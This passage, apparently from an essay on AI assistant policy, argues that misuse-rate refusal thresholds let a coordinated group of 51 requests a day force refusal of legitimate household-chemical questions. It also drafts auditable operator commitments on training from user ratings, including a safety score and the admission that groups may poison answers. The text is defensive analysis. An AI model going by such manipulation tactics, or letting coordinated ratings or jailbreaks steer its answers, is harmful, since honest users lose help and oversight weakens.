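Claude usually has options between a full answer and a refusal. For example, it could give honest people nearly everything they need by warning that mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas and advising them to open a window, without discussing how to produce more of the gas.

A rule based on how many people misuse answers would also give adversarial users a new way to affect everyone else. Suppose an operator refuses all requests on a subject once more than 1% of them look malicious. If people send 10,000 requests a day about household chemicals and 50 are malicious, the rate is 0.5% and the assistant still answers. An organised group could raise the rate above 1% by sending 51 more malicious requests a day, and the assistant would then refuse the 9,950 legitimate requests too. The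 group wouldn't need to poison any training data, because the operator's own rule would change the assistant's behaviour.

A policy based on expected harm is harder to manipulate in this way. The 51 extra requests would roughly double the apparent number of people misusing the answer, which isn't enough to reverse a decision with a hundredfold margin. Doubling could still tip a close decision, so an operator should investigate a sudden rise in malicious requests before changing the rule for everybody.

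### A statement an operator could defend

An operator that still wants to learn from its users could publish a statement like the following. The numbers are examples.

1. "We train on your conversations only if your training setting is on or you rate an answer." This describes the operator's own conduct and tells users about the exception for ratings. An auditor could draw 300 conversations at random from the training data and check each against the user's setting and ratings. If all 300 complied, the share of violations would probably be below 1%.

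2. "We train on at most one rating per account per week." An auditor could check this in the training data if the operator kept a random code for each account. The promise covers accounts, because the operator can't be sure that each one belongs to a different person.

3. "Users' ratings make up at most a tenth of the score we train on. A separate safety score makes up the rest and applies to every request." The auditor could confirm both parts from the training code. Applying the safety score everywhere avoids the gap in Meta's experiment with hearts. The operator doesn't promise that the safety score recognises every harmful answer.

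4. "Last month, our reviewers read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and found no seriously harmful answers, so the rate was probably below 1 in 10,000." The operator would have to publish its definition of serious harm and let outside reviewers grade part of the sample. The figure is an average over all subjects and wouldn't rule out a much higher rate for household chemicals.

5. "We decide what to refuse by weighing the likely harm against the help that honest people would lose, and we publish our reasons for each subject we restrict." Outsiders could read the reasons and dispute the estimates. The operator promises a way of deciding, since a jailbreak may still get round a refusal.

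6. "A coordinated group could still change some answers without our noticing. If we find that this has happened, we will publish what changed and train a replacement without the group's data." The admission is consistent with NIST's warning about foolproof defences. To keep the promise that follows it, the operator needs old versions of the model and the random account codes.
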